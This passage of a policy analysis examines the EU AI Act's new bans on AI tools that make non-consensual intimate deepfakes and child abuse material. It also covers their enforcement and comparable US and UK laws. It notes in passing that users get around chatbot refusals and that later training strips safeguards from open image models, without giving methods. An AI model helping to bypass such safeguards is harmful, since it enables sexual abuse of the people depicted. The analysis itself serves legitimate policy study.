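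### The EU's ban on tools

The EU amended the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, in July 2026. Two new prohibitions have applied since 2 December, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes their wording:

- **Article 5(1)(ba)** covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent.
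- **Article 5(1)(bb)** covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

The second prohibition covers wholly synthetic material, so it applies even if no real victim is found. It makes an exception where national law gives a defence, for example to police investigating a crime or to people testing whether a system complies with the ban.

Both prohibitions treat providers, who put an AI system on the market, differently from deployers, who use one. A provider breaks the rules if the system is intended to make the prohibited material. A provider also breaks them if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, not by producing it accidentally.

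The second case extends the ban beyond undressing apps to general image generators and chatbots, where it applies only to the part of the system that produces the prohibited content (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

The explanatory part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits the ban on intimate images. A picture counts as realistic if the person's face, voice or body appears in a credible, lifelike way, even in an absurd setting. The ban doesn't cover pictures of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, pictures of invented adults, or partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts and no sexual activity. An app that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent could therefore fall outside the ban, although many Grok users had asked for such pictures. Brightening an existing nude photo is also allowed, but making it more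 revealing isn't.

Companies can still offer tools for making sexual images of people who agree to it. Under the regulation, such a tool should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox for the uploader would hardly be enough, since the uploader may be the abuser.

The ban doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, because the AI Act doesn't count them as deployers. That leaves criminal law to deal with a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home. EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce such fakes and then make them public. They don't have to criminalize making a fake and keeping it private, though they can.

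### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The regulation lists many of the safeguards discussed earlier, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output filters, usage restrictions and ways for people to report abuse. No particular one is compulsory, but the measures a provider uses must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of prohibited output. Providers must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them, unless those attempts involve significant technical modification. They must also take reasonable corrective action when someone reports a workaround.

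What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. A company that offers its system through a website can monitor use and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either once people have downloaded it. The regulation names open-source release as a factor to consider. Koever adds that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, such as by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as if it were a new system.

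This protects the original developer from some claims, but not the provider of an app that undresses people on request. That provider seems to fall within the ban, because the user modifies nothing. Seven of the nine highly ranked image-editing apps that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face undressed people after one plain prompt.

The new article and the explanation of its scope don't settle whether adding an adapter counts as a "significant technical modification". A base model that has never learned what a particular person looks like can't depict her until someone adds an adapter, which may take only a download and a click. If that counts, the developer of the base model is probably not responsible, and whoever supplies the combination is. If it doesn't, many open-weight image models could need safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, because later training removes most of the protection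 that data filtering gives them.

It is also uncertain whether a file of weights alone counts as an AI system. The AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like an interface. A Hugging Face app has an interface, but an adapter alone does not. Stan (2026) likewise notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that bans of this kind target apps and not the models that sites host.

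The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Providers have to comply with the bans now, although the guidelines may still change.

### Fines and the duty to mark AI output

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky points out, it is whichever is lower. The 7% figure is the lower one for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which covers practically all of them. An undressing site with a turnover of €3 million could therefore be fined at most €210,000, and the authorities would have to find its owner first.

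A separate rule requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video as artificial in a form that software can read. This rule and a requirement to label deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The marks must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible, and tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the same reduction for small companies.

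The duty does little for victims of fake nudes, but it is more useful against fake news photos, where the harm depends on people believing them.

### The first day of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their 38 million worldwide. The only one that seemed to have disappeared was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This would fit with the ban working best on companies based in the EU, but one site is very little evidence, and it may have closed for another reason.

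Indicator, the publication behind the check, also tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person in it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sent the picture to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites seemed to try to comply mostly by asking users to confirm that they had consent.

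The Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) concluded that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards. The test doesn't quite prove this, because the person in the picture didn't exist and the ban covers only identifiable people. The sites could in theory treat photos of real people differently, though nothing suggests that they do. Mantzarlis proposes either giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos or letting testers legally use photos that real people have donated for testing.

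A check on the first day also can't show whether the ban will work, since no authority could have completed a case by then. The preparations for enforcement are more worrying. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and the Commission's AI Office does the rest. Koever cites a press report that Germany's Federal Network Agency has more than 40 new posts for its AI Act tasks. Austria had not named an authority almost 16 months after the deadline. A week before the ban, Grüne counted three countries that still lacked the basis for enforcing it. Earlier in the year, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press, in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, that the split of duties between national authorities and the AI Office wasn't yet fully defined.

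In November, 81 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to enforce the ban actively instead of waiting for complaints. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading through their services. It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

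Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Digital Services Act can address a tool built into a large platform, such as Grok on X, but not a standalone undressing app. The AI Act can cover the app. Pressure on search engines and app stores may still work faster than either law, because those companies are easy to find, unlike many owners of undressing sites.

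### The United States and the United Kingdom

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

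The act doesn't ban the tools or the private making of images. Its removal procedure applies to pictures rather than tools, so a woman who finds an adapter made to generate her likeness would have to rely on the host's own rules. She can report a picture only after she discovers it, and she has to file a new request for each new fake made with the same tool.

In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one. The newer offence applies to a person using an adapter at home, whom the AI Act doesn't cover. It is hard to enforce, because the police will seldom learn about a picture that never leaves somebody's computer.

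The UK has also adopted a 48-hour removal rule. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with EU law, which sets no fixed deadline. According to Digital Watch, a site that follows technology policy, the UK government also plans to make one report enough to have an image removed from every platform and blocked from future uploads. Internet providers would receive guidance on blocking sites that refuse to comply. In July 2026, Stan reported that the government planned to introduce a ban on nudification tools by the end of the year.

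The argument for regulating tools is that rules on sharing act too late. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, argues that victims used to have to seek a remedy after finding an image, while the ban stops the abuse at its source. Much abuse can also go unnoticed. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Most of the others appeared in search results and forum requests, or on pages that placed a link to an undressing tool next to their name, which a rule on removing images does little to address.

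### Is the standard too vague?

Developers can't tell from words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "sufficiently" how much protection is enough. This uncertainty is hardest on small open-source projects, which can't afford much legal advice. In April 2026, while the ban was still under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German organisation that studies automated decisions, warned that it could affect open-source AI more than intended. The organisation wanted the ban limited to systems that make these deepfakes possible without adequate safeguards and whose providers take no corrective action. According to Koever, it feared that developers might otherwise be liable for every conceivable misuse, which would hold back research and leave the market to a few large companies.

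The final text addresses part of this by making safeguards the test for general-purpose systems, taking the form of release into account and excluding significant technical modification. A more precise rule, such as one requiring a particular filter, would also have problems, because providers could install the filter and do nothing more, even after users had learned to bypass it. A flexible standard can become stricter as safeguards improve.

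But flexibility helps less where no good safeguard exists. A hosted service can add filters and improve them every week, though Koever notes that users can still get around the blocks that OpenAI and Google put on requests for nudes. For an open-weight image model, the best available protection may be weak. A developer who uses it would match the state of the art without sufficiently reducing the risk, and the regulation requires both. The guidelines would be most useful if they included a few such cases as worked examples, including a base model that produces abusive content only with an adapter.

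The sites that Indicator tested can't easily defend themselves by saying the requirements are vague, because they advertise that they undress people in photos. Regulators can argue that this is the sites' intended purpose without having to decide how good a filter must be.

### Do users move to private tools?

Bans may push people towards software they run themselves, where no company can filter, monitor or remove anything. The most direct evidence is Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, from September 2026. That May, 4chan closed its "Adult Requests" board, a major source of sexual deepfakes, and the Take It Down Act's removal duty began the same month. Over the following months, users of the site's technology board shared dozens of guides to running image models at home, often with links to adapters. The guides rarely mentioned fake nudes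 of real people, but some users who replied wanted to make them.

Open Measures found more than 36,000 posts from 20 May to 8 September that contained at least one of 41 terms related to AI images. Discussion increased in late June and jumped in early August. The organisation attributes only part of the increase to people interested in sexual images, and the timing does not closely match events in May. The search terms included the names of particular models, so new releases could also have caused the jump. The published chart begins on 20 May, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

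Together with the rise in posting on other forums after MrDeepFakes closed, this makes it likely that some committed users move when a source disappears, but it doesn't show that everyone does. Running a model at home takes suitable hardware and some patience, and the thousands of unanswered requests on 4chan suggest that many people who want these pictures can't or won't make them themselves. People who tap an advertisement for an undressing app are even less likely to follow an installation guide.

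So a ban on tools could reduce the number of people who make these images while leaving the most determined ones with better skills and less supervision. Whether it reduces harm overall depends on how many images each group makes and whom they target. Casual users of undressing websites are probably the main threat to schoolchildren and other private individuals. Making those websites harder to find and pay for could help these victims even if every experienced user switched to private tools.
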